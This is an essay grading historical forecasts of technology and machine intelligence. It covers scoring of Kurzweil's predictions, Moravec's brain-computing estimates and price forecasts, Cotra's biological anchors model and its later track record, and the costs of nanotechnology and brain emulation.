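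These percentages also count verdicts rather than predictions. Luu averaged the marks for each statement in the 2019 data. About 12 per cent of the verdicts were "true", but only 3 of the 105 statements had an average closer to "true" than to "weakly true", because the favourable verdicts were scattered over many statements that other assessors had rejected. To find how many predictions came true, a grader should first settle each one by average or majority, then count. This matters even more in the 2009 data, because the volunteer who graded everything supplied about a third of the verdicts. Armstrong and colleagues found that giving each volunteer equal weight moved the totals by only about a percentage point, but that doesn't show which statements the volunteers agreed on.

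Luu's 7 per cent is less of an outlier than it seems. His list includes forecasts for 2019, and the assessors also thought poorly of the twenty-year forecasts. When a forecast joined several claims with "and", he required all of them to be true, and he gave no credit for near misses. But he worked alone from somebody else's summary of the books, and left a few items unrated because he didn't think they were worth looking up. Counting the doubtful cases as correct would raise the score to 7 out of 62, or 11 per cent.

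Obvious statements push scores the other way. In 2020 Armstrong told his assessors to ignore how trivial a prediction was, so a prediction that the underclass would survive counted as much as one about a revolution in computing. An author who makes ten bold claims and gets two right has a hit rate of 20 per cent. If he adds thirty safe claims and gets 29 of them right, his rate rises to 78 per cent, though he knows no more about the future. Safe claims are hard to remove afterwards because many things look obvious once they have happened. One volunteer, commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil*, admitted to marking such statements true because there was no principled way to leave them out.

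Many of the claims also share assumptions, so they tend to be right or wrong together. All five of the unanimous failures for 2019 assumed that virtual reality would by then be good enough to mistake for reality, so the same mistake was counted five times. A commenter gave the extreme example of someone predicting computer speed for each of a thousand consecutive minutes, who would be right almost every time or wrong almost every time. Kurzweil's hardware forecasts overlap less than that, but still a good deal. Grouping the statements by shared assumption and publishing the number of groups would show how much independent evidence there is, but no one did this for any of the six scores.

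### Early, too fast or wrong

Kurzweil's defenders often say that he gets the facts right and the dates wrong. In one version of this defence, he is about ten years early, so his predictions for 2019 should come true in 2029. In the other, he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does, so the twenty years from 1999 to 2019 become forty and the same predictions should come true in 2039. One reader of the 2020 results gave the first version a 15 per cent chance of being right and the second 25 per cent. Armstrong expected no consistent pattern.

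A grader can't use the 2009 statements to choose between the two versions, because both move them to 2019. The 2019 statements will eventually make that possible, but the versions move those to 2029 and 2039, and neither year has come. In December 2026, 27 years after the book, a grader can check whether the missing items are getting closer to coming true. Any 2019 statement that is still false already has a lateness factor of at least 1.35. The six below are a deliberate mixture, so they don't give a new hit rate.

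| Kurzweil's statement for 2019 | December 2026 | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Computers make their own art and music in every field of the arts | True, since roughly 2022 to 2024 | A few years early, with a lateness factor of about 1.2 |
| People talk and gesture to computers instead of using keyboards | False, although computers now understand speech well | Right about the machines, wrong about habits |
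| Computers do most of the driving | False, though driverless taxis operate in several cities | Late, by an unknown amount |
| Electronic memory has fully replaced spinning disks | False, because data centres still buy them | Late, and "fully" may keep it false for years |
| Simulated touch over the whole body is widely available and convincing | False, with nothing close on sale | Very late, or wrong in kind |
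| Lattices of carbon nanotubes are a prevalent form of computer circuitry | False, because chips are still silicon | Wrong in kind so far |

No single correction fits all these predictions. The artists arrived sooner than they would have if we added ten years to the forecast or doubled the wait, and neither adjustment can date the nanotubes. A comment added to *Assessing Kurzweil* in about 2020 suggests a better way to divide the predictions. The commenter thought Kurzweil had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but had done much better on software, where speech recognition, captions and translation had only just become good enough. The past few years have strengthened that case.

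Some of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 already fail under both versions of the excuse. He expected people to produce most of their text by speaking, but in 2026 they still type most of it, so the wait is at least 2.7 times as long as he forecast. The intelligent roads he predicted haven't been built either, and driverless cars use their own sensors instead.

Habit also makes dates hard to correct. Kurzweil said that by 2019 most teaching and most meetings would be remote. That didn't happen until the pandemic made it true for much of 2020, and then most people went back. The technology had been adequate for about a decade, so he was right that people could work this way. His mistake was expecting them to choose to, and changing the date doesn't correct that.

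### Other forecasters, graded the same way

Kurzweil's 7 per cent is in the middle of the scores that Luu gave other futurists. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, so he did not choose them for their success or failure. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent for roughly the first half of *Visions* (1997), and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10 per cent for *Futurewise* (1998). Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, and John Naisbitt, who wrote *Megatrends*, mostly made predictions too vague to grade. Jacque Fresco, Buckminster Fuller and Gerard O'Neill made few predictions whose dates had passed, and Luu found hardly any of those correct.

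Luu thinks these writers applied one or two big ideas to everything, without knowing each subject well enough to see where the idea stopped working. Dixon noticed that phone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005, even though he also expected mobile phones to spread. Kaku judged technologies by whether they relied on quantum effects, and expected the microprocessor to be obsolete by 2020. Kurzweil's big idea is exponential growth. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year annually. Luu found that the actual annual gain at the time was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that it had been roughly steady or slowing for decades.

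For contrast, Luu looked at people whose forecasts he remembered as good. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 4.5 out of 9 on predictions about his own trade, most of them for the next five to ten years. Luu graded him as strictly as the futurists, so strict grading can't be the whole reason they did badly. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets, mainly by betting against other people's extravagant claims. He narrowly won one of them, a 2008 bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, because Britain left at the end of January 2020. Luu acknowledges that choosing these people from memory favours those who succeeded. Forecasting one's own industry for a few years is also easier than forecasting all of society for twenty, so his comparison supports the value of detailed knowledge but doesn't prove it.

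Armstrong and colleagues think Kurzweil's record supports his central model, the continued exponential growth of computing, whereas Luu blames the model. Armstrong and colleagues also count Kurzweil's inflated self-assessment as a reason to distrust his personal judgement. Both views are partly right, because the trend held up much better for computing than for life expectancy, and Kurzweil relied on his own judgement when he extended it from one to the other.

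Much more favorable scores come from Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy that Karnofsky commissioned in 2022, when he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. He wanted writers who had thought about future technology but weren't famous for getting it right, and chose the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction: Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb collected about a third of their non-fiction, extracted the predictions and hired people to help grade them. It then offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet entry they got corrected. The figures here cover predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

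| Author | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the ambiguous cases | Hit rate counting them as misses | Hit rate on difficult claims, without the ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% |

Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a manned expedition. He also expected telephones with screens for reading documents and ground vehicles that traveled a foot or two above the road. Clarke predicted in 1949 that robots would be exploring all over Mars by 1983. Heinlein predicted both that the common cold would be conquered and that people would still be looking for a cure.

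Karnofsky finds Asimov impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein bad. He would accept calling the three together "mediocre" but not "hopeless". He thinks they put in very little effort by the standards of a serious forecast, so he considers getting about half their predictions right respectable. He rates Kurzweil between "mediocre" and "fine", because his predictions were too aggressive but included some notable hits.

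Luu thinks Karnofsky's reading of the results is too generous. One entry that Arb marked unambiguously right was a string of questions about whether computers would spoil professional sport, which no outcome could have made false. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average horizon of the same author's dated ones. Some of Arb's other verdicts were too harsh, or at least arguably so. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years later, and the first person went into orbit twelve years later. Arb marked the prediction incorrect, and a reader of Karnofsky's essay protested. The verdict makes sense only if "space travel" meant something closer to routine passenger flights.

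Luu's criticism is reason enough not to conclude from Asimov's 44 per cent and Kurzweil's 7 that Asimov was six times as good. The two scores come from applying different rules to different kinds of sentence. But the novelists still score between 28 and 40 per cent when every near miss counts against them, so lenient scoring of near misses alone doesn't explain why they score higher than Luu's futurists.

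### When a low hit rate is still informative

Armstrong and colleagues call a correctness rate of 42 per cent (their rounding of the volunteers' 43) impressive, because many of Kurzweil's claims were specific and sometimes failed for that reason. For instance, he predicted that people would harvest idle computing power across the internet to make virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain. He would have been right if he had predicted only that "people will share computing power".

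The reply is sound in principle. If well-informed people at the time would have given each of twenty claims a 5 per cent chance, they would have expected one to come true. An author who got six right would have a hit rate of only 30 per cent, but would have taught readers far more than an author who scored 90 per cent on claims that everybody already believed. *Futurism's Track Record* gives a similar impression, based on many old forecasts but not on a systematic survey. It suggests that futurists tend to be much better than the educated opinion of their day at judging what will be technically possible, too optimistic about when, and no better than anyone else at predicting the long-term social consequences.

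Whether this helps Kurzweil depends on which claims came true. Luu argues that Kurzweil's correct predictions were the dull ones, such as continued economic growth and wider use of cochlear implants, already rising steadily in 1999. If so, his bold claims were all wrong. The volunteers' results are more favourable. They gave their second-highest mark for 2019 to a forecast that people would use near-unbreakable encryption while databases somewhere recorded practically their every move, which Armstrong considers far from trivial for 1999. Arb's grading of difficulty shows how much a separate score for bold claims can reveal, since Clarke did better on his difficult predictions than on the rest, while Heinlein got one right out of seventeen.

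Arb's staff had to judge the difficulty of predictions decades later, already knowing what had happened. The best evidence of a claim's boldness would be what readers thought of it when the book came out. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* remembered reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in high school and noting in the margins which predictions seemed believable, and offered to look for the copy at home.

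## Errors about computing power

Several of the best-known predicted dates for machine minds come from charts of computer prices. Each author estimates how fast a brain calculates, finds the year when an affordable computer will be equally fast, and expects human-level machines around that time. Moravec's price forecasts have held up well, and Kurzweil's haven't. Both men tried to predict when a $1,000 computer would match the speed of a brain, but that price leaves out the cost of making a mind to run on it.

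### McCarthy against Moravec

In the early 1970s Moravec was McCarthy's student, working on computer vision with pairs of images. The laboratory's PDP-10 ran just under a million instructions a second, which was far too slow for even that work in real time. Moravec concluded that AI needed much faster machines. McCarthy thought it needed ideas, and joked that two Newtons and three Einsteins would be enough. In 1974 Moravec wrote up his first estimate of the speed required, based on a comparison between switching in the brain and in circuits. He arrived at a trillion operations a second, about a million times the PDP-10's speed, and he recalls that other researchers considered this horribly pessimistic.

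Moravec's best evidence was that the typical AI program had about a million instructions per second to work with from 1960 to 1990, while computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful. Computer prices fell, but AI budgets fell just as fast. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) traces AI researchers' machines from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Their computers began to speed up around 1990, and within a few years programs could read print, take dictation and drive a van across the country.

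The timing supports Moravec, though methods were changing too. Programmers built the character readers of the late 1980s by hand, with a separate detector for each part of a letter. A decade later, the best character readers learned everything from examples. Moravec thought faster machines had made this learning practical, but researchers still had to invent the methods.

Training GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 10²³ operations, which would take a PDP-10 three billion years. McCarthy was therefore wrong that the computers of his day were powerful enough, at least for every method that anyone has made work, though nobody can rule out an undiscovered program that would think on a PDP-10. He was right that ideas were also missing, since nobody in his laboratory in 1975 would have known what to run on a modern data centre.

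### From the retina to the brain

For *Mind Children*, Moravec replaced the switching estimate with a comparison from his own field. The retina, at the back of the eye, does some simple and well-understood processing before it sends anything to the brain, and robot vision programs do something similar. Moravec set out the calculation most fully in his 1998 paper:

1. The retina checks about a million points of an image for edges or movement, ten times a second.
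2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each check.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second.
4. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so matching the brain takes 10⁹ × 100,000 = 10¹⁴.

In 1988 his answer had been 10¹³. He later recalled that he had scaled up by the number of neurons, then switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. But the 1998 paper gives 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, a ratio of only 1,000, which would make the answer 10¹². The choice of what to scale by can change the result a hundredfold, equivalent to about thirteen years of progress if computers double in speed every two years.

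The 1998 total works out to 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron. Moravec admitted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send a thousand precisely timed pulses a second. He was estimating the computing power that very efficient programs would need to do the same job as groups of about a thousand neurons. Nobody had written such programs outside vision and a few similar fields, so his estimate took for granted most of the software that McCarthy was waiting for.

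Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no separate measurement of that fraction. Chess programs also kept improving. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires at grandmaster level while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million. Applying Moravec's reasoning to the phone would give an estimate for the brain about ten thousand times lower.

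### Grading the price forecasts

Moravec compared his estimate of the brain's computing power with a century of computing prices. The calculating speed that a given sum could buy rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980. He wanted to predict the year when computing power equal to a brain's would cost about $1,000, because he thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only once they were cheaper than people.

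In 1988, Hans Moravec forecast that a $1,000 computer would be able to do 10¹³ operations a second by 2030. In March 2017, Nvidia launched a $699 graphics card, the GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, with a rated peak of about 1.1 × 10¹³. The buyer also needed a computer to put it in, but prices had roughly doubled since 1988, so the two together could cost less than $1,000 in 1988 money. The card arrived 29 years into the 42 that Moravec had allowed, which gives a lateness factor of about 0.7. The supercomputer half of the forecast had come true by 2004, with Virginia Tech's $6 million cluster. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), a list of interview questions, calls the $1,000 forecast "remarkably accurate", although it was too cautious by at least thirteen years.

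In 1998 he predicted that home computers would reach his new figure, 10¹⁴, before 2030. Nvidia's RTX 5090, which went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999 (about $1,000 in 1998 dollars), has a rated peak just above that.

Both grades are for speed alone. Moravec also argued that a computer needs about one byte of memory for each instruction it performs per second, and that the brain has the same ratio. By that rule, the 2017 card should have had ten trillion bytes, but it had eleven billion, about a thousandth of that. The forecast covered only speed, so it still counts as true, but the card was much less like his idea of a brain than you would expect from its speed.

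In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. The result was 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, which he expected a $1,000 computer to match by 2019. The best graphics card at about that price in 2019, Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti, had a rated peak of 1.3 × 10¹³ calculations a second. That was about 1,500 times too slow, or about 200 times too slow on the less precise arithmetic that neural networks can use. In 2001 he moved the date to 2023, but as of December 2026 no $1,000 computer has reached that speed.

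| Forecast for $1,000 | Operations a second | Due | Doubling time it needed from 1998 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | 2030 | 27 months | True by 2017 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Before 2030 | 22 months | True by 2025, for the card alone and in 1998 money |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2019 | 10 months | False |

The doubling times start from the 500 million instructions a second that Moravec reported for AI programs in 1998. Between then and the 2019 card, speed doubled about every 17 months. Moravec's forecasts could still have come true if growth had slowed, but Kurzweil's required it to speed up.

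Kurzweil believed that computing power grew doubly exponentially, meaning that its doubling time kept shrinking. Moravec also saw the doubling time shrink, from two years in the decades after the Second World War to 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. He thought it might shrink further, but his forecast dates, unlike Kurzweil's, didn't depend on a further decrease.

Luu, who followed the chip industry's plans at the time, remembers that engineers expected the opposite, that further shrinking of transistors would bring much smaller gains in speed than before. For decades, smaller transistors had run faster without making a given area of chip use more power, a pattern called Dennard scaling, but engineers could see that this was about to end. They also expected delays in the wires between transistors to become a bigger problem than delays in the transistors themselves. Undergraduate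 courses covered all this. The recent burst of progress came from a temporary race among companies to beat a shared industry schedule.

Luu also thinks Kurzweil's curve bent upwards largely because of one data point from before silicon chips. That point pulled down the early end of the fitted curve, and the kind of curve Kurzweil seems to have used then had to rise steeply at the other end. Chip makers did keep total speed growing, mainly by putting thousands of simple processors side by side. This suits graphics and neural networks but does little to speed up a program that has to work one step at a time.

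### What a brain's speed leaves out

The GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card sold in 2017, matched Moravec's 1988 estimate of the human brain's computing power. Running at its rated peak, the card would have needed about 900 years to train GPT-3.

On that estimate, the card was fast enough to run a mind but not to train one. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that this figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the initial training on text. A reply pointed out that, because Kaplan wrote "most", the largest models may have used more.

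A brain performs fewer than 10²⁶ operations in thirty years, but how many fewer depends on the estimate of its speed. Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, concluded in 2020 that the brain probably performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second, and the table uses the middle of that range.

| Estimate | Operations a second | Total over thirty years | A 10²⁶ training run is larger by |
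|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | 10²² | 10,000 times |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 10²³ | 1,000 times |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 100 times |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 times |

Moravec recognized that training would take bigger machines. His 1998 paper describes factories where supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, would learn from large sets of examples and copy the results into every robot. A supercomputer of that size would do a little under 10²⁴ operations in a hundred days. That is about a hundred times too low by the standard of 2026, but his larger error was leaving the training machine out of his price forecast.

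Training also needs data. Engineers estimate the training compute of a language model as roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of word fragments in the training text. For GPT-3, N was 175 billion and D was 300 billion, which gives about 3 × 10²³ operations. Someone who read eight hours a day for seventy years would read only about three billion words. In 1992, researchers at Carnegie Mellon could train a speech recogniser on a few hundred hours of recordings from volunteers. Later language models depended on billions of people putting their writing online, and forecasters could not tell from chip prices when that would happen.

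Better algorithms, by contrast, reduce the compute a given result requires. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to them, though he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. His colleague Sam McCandlish also credits them with much of the recent improvement and says outsiders overestimate how much compute Claude takes to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

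Algorithmic progress is much harder to extrapolate than chip prices. OpenAI published a measure of how well 13 of its models, before any reinforcement learning, predict code they haven't seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Those figures combine the effects of better algorithms and larger training runs, but they show how suddenly the overall rate of progress can change. The two effects are also hard to separate because many algorithmic improvements help only in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a new design has the same effect as multiplying compute by 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by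 4 in a run of 10²⁵.

The last omission is how much people will pay for computing power. Moravec asked in 1998 why anyone would "tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar asset to develop one ersatz-human" when there were millions of inexpensive real ones. He expected AI researchers to wait until the power became cheap. But he also explained in the same paper that a trained program can be copied into any number of machines, which is a good reason to spend heavily on the original. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Some of that money pays for research and for serving customers, but the amounts are far beyond what Moravec thought anyone would risk.

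Leaving out training and data makes a forecast too early, while leaving out better algorithms and bigger budgets makes it too late. These errors can offset each other, so a forecaster who ignores all four factors could predict roughly the right year by luck. An accurate date therefore wouldn't show that computing speed was what mattered.

### The biological anchors report

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote a forecast of transformative AI (AI that would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did) that tried to include most of these terms. She started from Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations a second and allowed ten times as much for a computer, because she expected engineers to be less efficient than evolution. She then estimated how much compute it would take to train a network of that size with 2020 methods.

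*Biological Anchors* lists her six answers, which she called anchors because each ties the requirement to something in biology. Three scale up from existing neural networks and differ in how long the system must act before it gets feedback on its performance: minutes (10³⁰ operations), hours (10³³) or years (10³⁶). A fourth counts the operations a human brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴. The largest, 10⁴¹, counts those of every nervous system in the history of evolution, treating all animals as nematode worms because the others hardly affect the total. The last treats the human genome as the set of weights and gives 10³³.

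Cotra weighted the anchors by plausibility, with half the weight on the two shorter neural-network versions and only 5 per cent on the human lifetime. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, so a run of 10³³ would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years, and that developers would spend more each year. Her forecast depends on when the falling cost meets the rising budget. She gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

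In the 2021 essay that also contains the disputed reading of *Mind Children*, Yudkowsky argues that no such calculation can predict when AI will arrive. He says the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Only the amount of available computing power has a usable graph. A brain shows how much computing power a mind needed when evolution built it, using methods that engineers won't copy. Similarly, he argues, a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AI for the year when computers could draw that much.

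Yudkowsky also thinks such estimates tend to be too high, because they assume the best method known today, and over thirty years somebody will probably find one that needs less computing power. He tested Cotra's assumed rate of algorithmic progress against AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go professional in 2016. At that rate, 2006 methods could have produced the same result with only 8 to 16 times the computing power that AlphaGo used. Yudkowsky found this absurd, since in 2006 researchers were only beginning to train networks with more than a few layers.

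His comparison with energy only partly supports his objection. Compute has turned out to be closely related to what neural networks can do, and developers can predict fairly well how a model will improve if they train it with more compute. Nobody has found a similar relation for watts. But developers can know that more compute helps without knowing how much is enough, so his objection still holds on that point.

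Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method as a way to set limits on the likely dates. Those limits are very wide, since the highest anchor is 10¹⁷ times the lowest. By 2023, developers had trained models with more than the 10²⁴ operations of the lowest anchor, and transformative AI did not follow. Cotra had expected this and had given that anchor little weight.

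The commenter David Schneider-Joseph found a more specific weakness, which Alexander reported in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra estimated how efficient AI would be relative to a brain by comparing other inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of those comparisons would have given about the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they contain almost no information about the state of AI in 2020.

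### How the forecast has fared

Nobody can grade even the earliest of Cotra's probabilities until 2031, but her assumptions about the yearly trends are easier to check. Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), checks them with a 2025 report card by John Crox, who used measurements from the research group Epoch AI.

| Assumption | Cotra in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
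| Spending on the largest training runs | $1 billion by 2025, then doubling every two years | Close |
| Price of compute | Halves about every 2.5 years | Close |
| Length of training runs | Left out | Runs grew longer |
| Algorithmic progress | About 30 per cent a year | About 200 per cent a year |

The last row accounts for most of the error. Over six years, growth of 30 per cent a year makes each operation about 5 times as useful, whereas growth of 200 per cent makes it about 730 times as useful. Cotra had relied mainly on one study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier fell 44-fold in seven years. She then assumed a slower rate because she thought researchers improve faster on a simple, well-defined test than on a task as broad as transformative AI. Later work found the reverse, because the hardest tasks leave more room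 for improvement than an old test does. She had warned that she spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model.

By Epoch's figures, growth in compute multiplied by improvement in algorithms gives total progress of 10.7-fold a year. In 2023 Davidson revised Cotra's model to allow for AI that speeds up AI research, and his median was 2043. Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's version and got 2030. A cruder calculation gives about the same date. If each operation is 730 times as useful as in 2020, a 10²⁶ run in 2026 is worth about 7 × 10²⁸ of Cotra's operations. That is a fourteenth of her lowest neural-network anchor, and at 10.7-fold a year, runs would reach the middle one, 10³³, in about four more years. Neither calculation shows that 10³³ is the right target, and the rates may not last.

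Alexander concludes that most of the method worked and that one bad number made the predicted date wrong. Cotra gave less than a 10 per cent chance to timelines as short as those most forecasters now predict. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had diagnosed this overconfidence earlier. The model treated the rates of progress as fixed numbers, so its final answer left out her uncertainty about them.

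Some readers suspect that Cotra started with a respectable answer around 2050 and would have adjusted something else if she had corrected her rate of algorithmic progress upward. When she shortened her median to 2040 in 2022, she listed several reasons, and none was a simple increase in that rate. Alexander came to doubt the suspicion because Cotra had hardly any other studies to choose from. Nobody can test it now, but it is hard to dismiss because her forecast has so many adjustable numbers.

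Yudkowsky did better than Cotra on the date. He said that AI would arrive before 2050 whether current methods paid off quickly or somebody replaced them, and his Go example identified the number that turned out to be wrong. His view that progress would not be measurable has held up less well. Alexander finds that no new approach has overturned the trends and that large neural networks trained on more compute account for most of the gains. The best counterexample is that, from about 2024, developers greatly improved models by teaching them to reason at length before answering. The improvement came from using more compute to run the models, a quantity that Cotra's forecast held fixed. Whether that counts as a new approach or just a better algorithm depends on how broadly one defines "algorithm", which Yudkowsky didn't define in advance.

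### Recognising the error in a book

*Power and Presence* opens with a clear example of a forecast based on computing power: "The arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power." A reader can test a claim like this by removing every sentence about chips and looking for any other reason to believe the date. Moravec offers very little else, apart from evidence that AI improved once its computers did.

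If a forecast gives operations per second and a price for one machine, but not the total computation needed for training or who would pay for it, its date is for hardware only. Readers can also calculate the doubling time that the forecast requires, as in the table of price forecasts. If it is shorter than any the industry has sustained, the author should explain which engineering change will make it possible, not just point to a curve that bends upwards.

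Sceptics can make the same mistake in reverse. Cotra's middle anchor would have cost ten quadrillion dollars in 2020, which Alexander puts at about twenty times all the money in the world. An author who assumed that prices and algorithms would stay as they were in 2020 could have called human-level AI permanently unaffordable.

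## Errors about what minds would be made of

Moravec and Kurzweil could forecast machine minds from charts of computing prices because they thought any material would do if it calculated fast enough for the money. Other authors thought the material mattered. Some expected machine minds to arrive on something new, such as molecular machinery or a copied human brain, while others denied that a digital computer could have a mind. These two claims need separate grades. A machine mind on ordinary chips would prove the forecast of a new material wrong, but some of those who denied that computers could have minds would not accept it as a mind.

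The neural networks behind the leading AI systems of 2026 run on mass-produced silicon chips, many of them developed from graphics processors for video games.

### Molecular machines and nanotubes

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, popularized nanotechnology with *Engines of Creation* (1986). He proposed "assemblers", machines smaller than bacteria that would position reactive molecules one at a time and could copy themselves. Their computers might be mechanical, using sliding molecular rods to carry signals. In his best-known example, an operator fills a vat with fluid full of assemblers and lowers in a plate holding a tiny computer with the plans. Less than a day later, the operator lifts out a rocket engine made largely of diamond and sapphire.

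Drexler's main evidence was that molecular machines already build whales and redwoods. That shows physics allows such machines, but not that engineers can design general-purpose ones. According to MIT Technology Review, he expected all this within a few decades. Forty years later, nobody has built the kind of assembler he described, so if "a few" means three, it will have taken at least 1.3 times as long as he forecast.

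It would be unfair to count this as a failed forecast about minds, because Drexler did not think AI had to wait for assemblers. His chapter on thinking machines starts from the chess programs and expert systems of his day, and he saw assemblers as a way to make much faster hardware for AI. He also wrote that some AI systems would have few human traits and would "serve only as powerful engines of design". That has held up well, since neural networks now design new proteins, which he had suggested as the first stage of molecular machinery. AI on silicon is therefore helping to develop the technology that he thought might speed up AI.

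Kurzweil expected flat silicon chips to reach their limits by about 2020 and three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes to replace them. Engineers at MIT made a working nanotube processor in 2019, the year he had predicted such circuits would be prevalent. It had about 14,000 transistors, while the best gaming graphics card on sale that year had 18.6 billion. His price forecast depended on computing speed doubling every ten months, which silicon didn't achieve, so he had good reason to want a new material.

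Kurzweil can reply that his general argument never depended on nanotubes, only on some technology continuing the trend. Armstrong and colleagues similarly note in his favour that Moore's law has survived changes of substrate. But one of their examples, the graphics processor, is a new design that still uses silicon.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil also predicted that by 2019 engineers would be improving neural networks with algorithms found by scanning the brain. He expected most computing to be devoted to neural networks and to programs that evolve by trial and error. He was much more accurate about the importance of neural networks than about where their designs would come from.

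### How to copy a brain

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson described a society of "ems", human brains scanned and emulated on computers. An employer could train one em for a job, then copy it a million times to create a workforce. He expected cheap ems within perhaps a century. According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, he thought this required three technologies: fast, cheap computers; fast, cheap brain scanners; and good models of brain cells.

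*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the causes of the original's behavior, from a simulation, which only matches the outputs. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if someone asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would contain the memory itself, or report that it had none.

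Scanning the wiring destroys the brain. Researchers preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The first complete map, of a roundworm, cost about $16,500 a neuron, while recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100. The table applies the zebrafish price to the animals Zanichelli and colleagues cover, although a mouse or human neuron is larger and harder to trace.

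| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped by 2025 | Cost at $100 a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | All | $30,000 |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brains imaged, corrections under way | $10 million |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | All | $14 million |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre out of more than 400 | $7 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre out of more than a million | $8.6 trillion |

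Proofreading a map of a mouse brain would cost far more than imaging the brain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, estimated that the imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, reports that human proofreading would add $7 billion to $21 billion. Better AI could make brain maps much cheaper by reducing the need for this proofreading. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a price of around $1 a neuron by 2030, which would bring the cost of a human brain map down to around $86 billion.

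The wiring alone doesn't determine how the neurons behave. Modellers also need to know how strongly each connection acts and how easily each cell fires, which they can learn only by recording living brains. Nobody has recorded every neuron in any animal's brain. The closest attempts cover about half of the roundworm's neurons and 80 per cent of the zebrafish larva's brain, usually at 1 to 30 images a second, which is too slow to catch individual nerve pulses.

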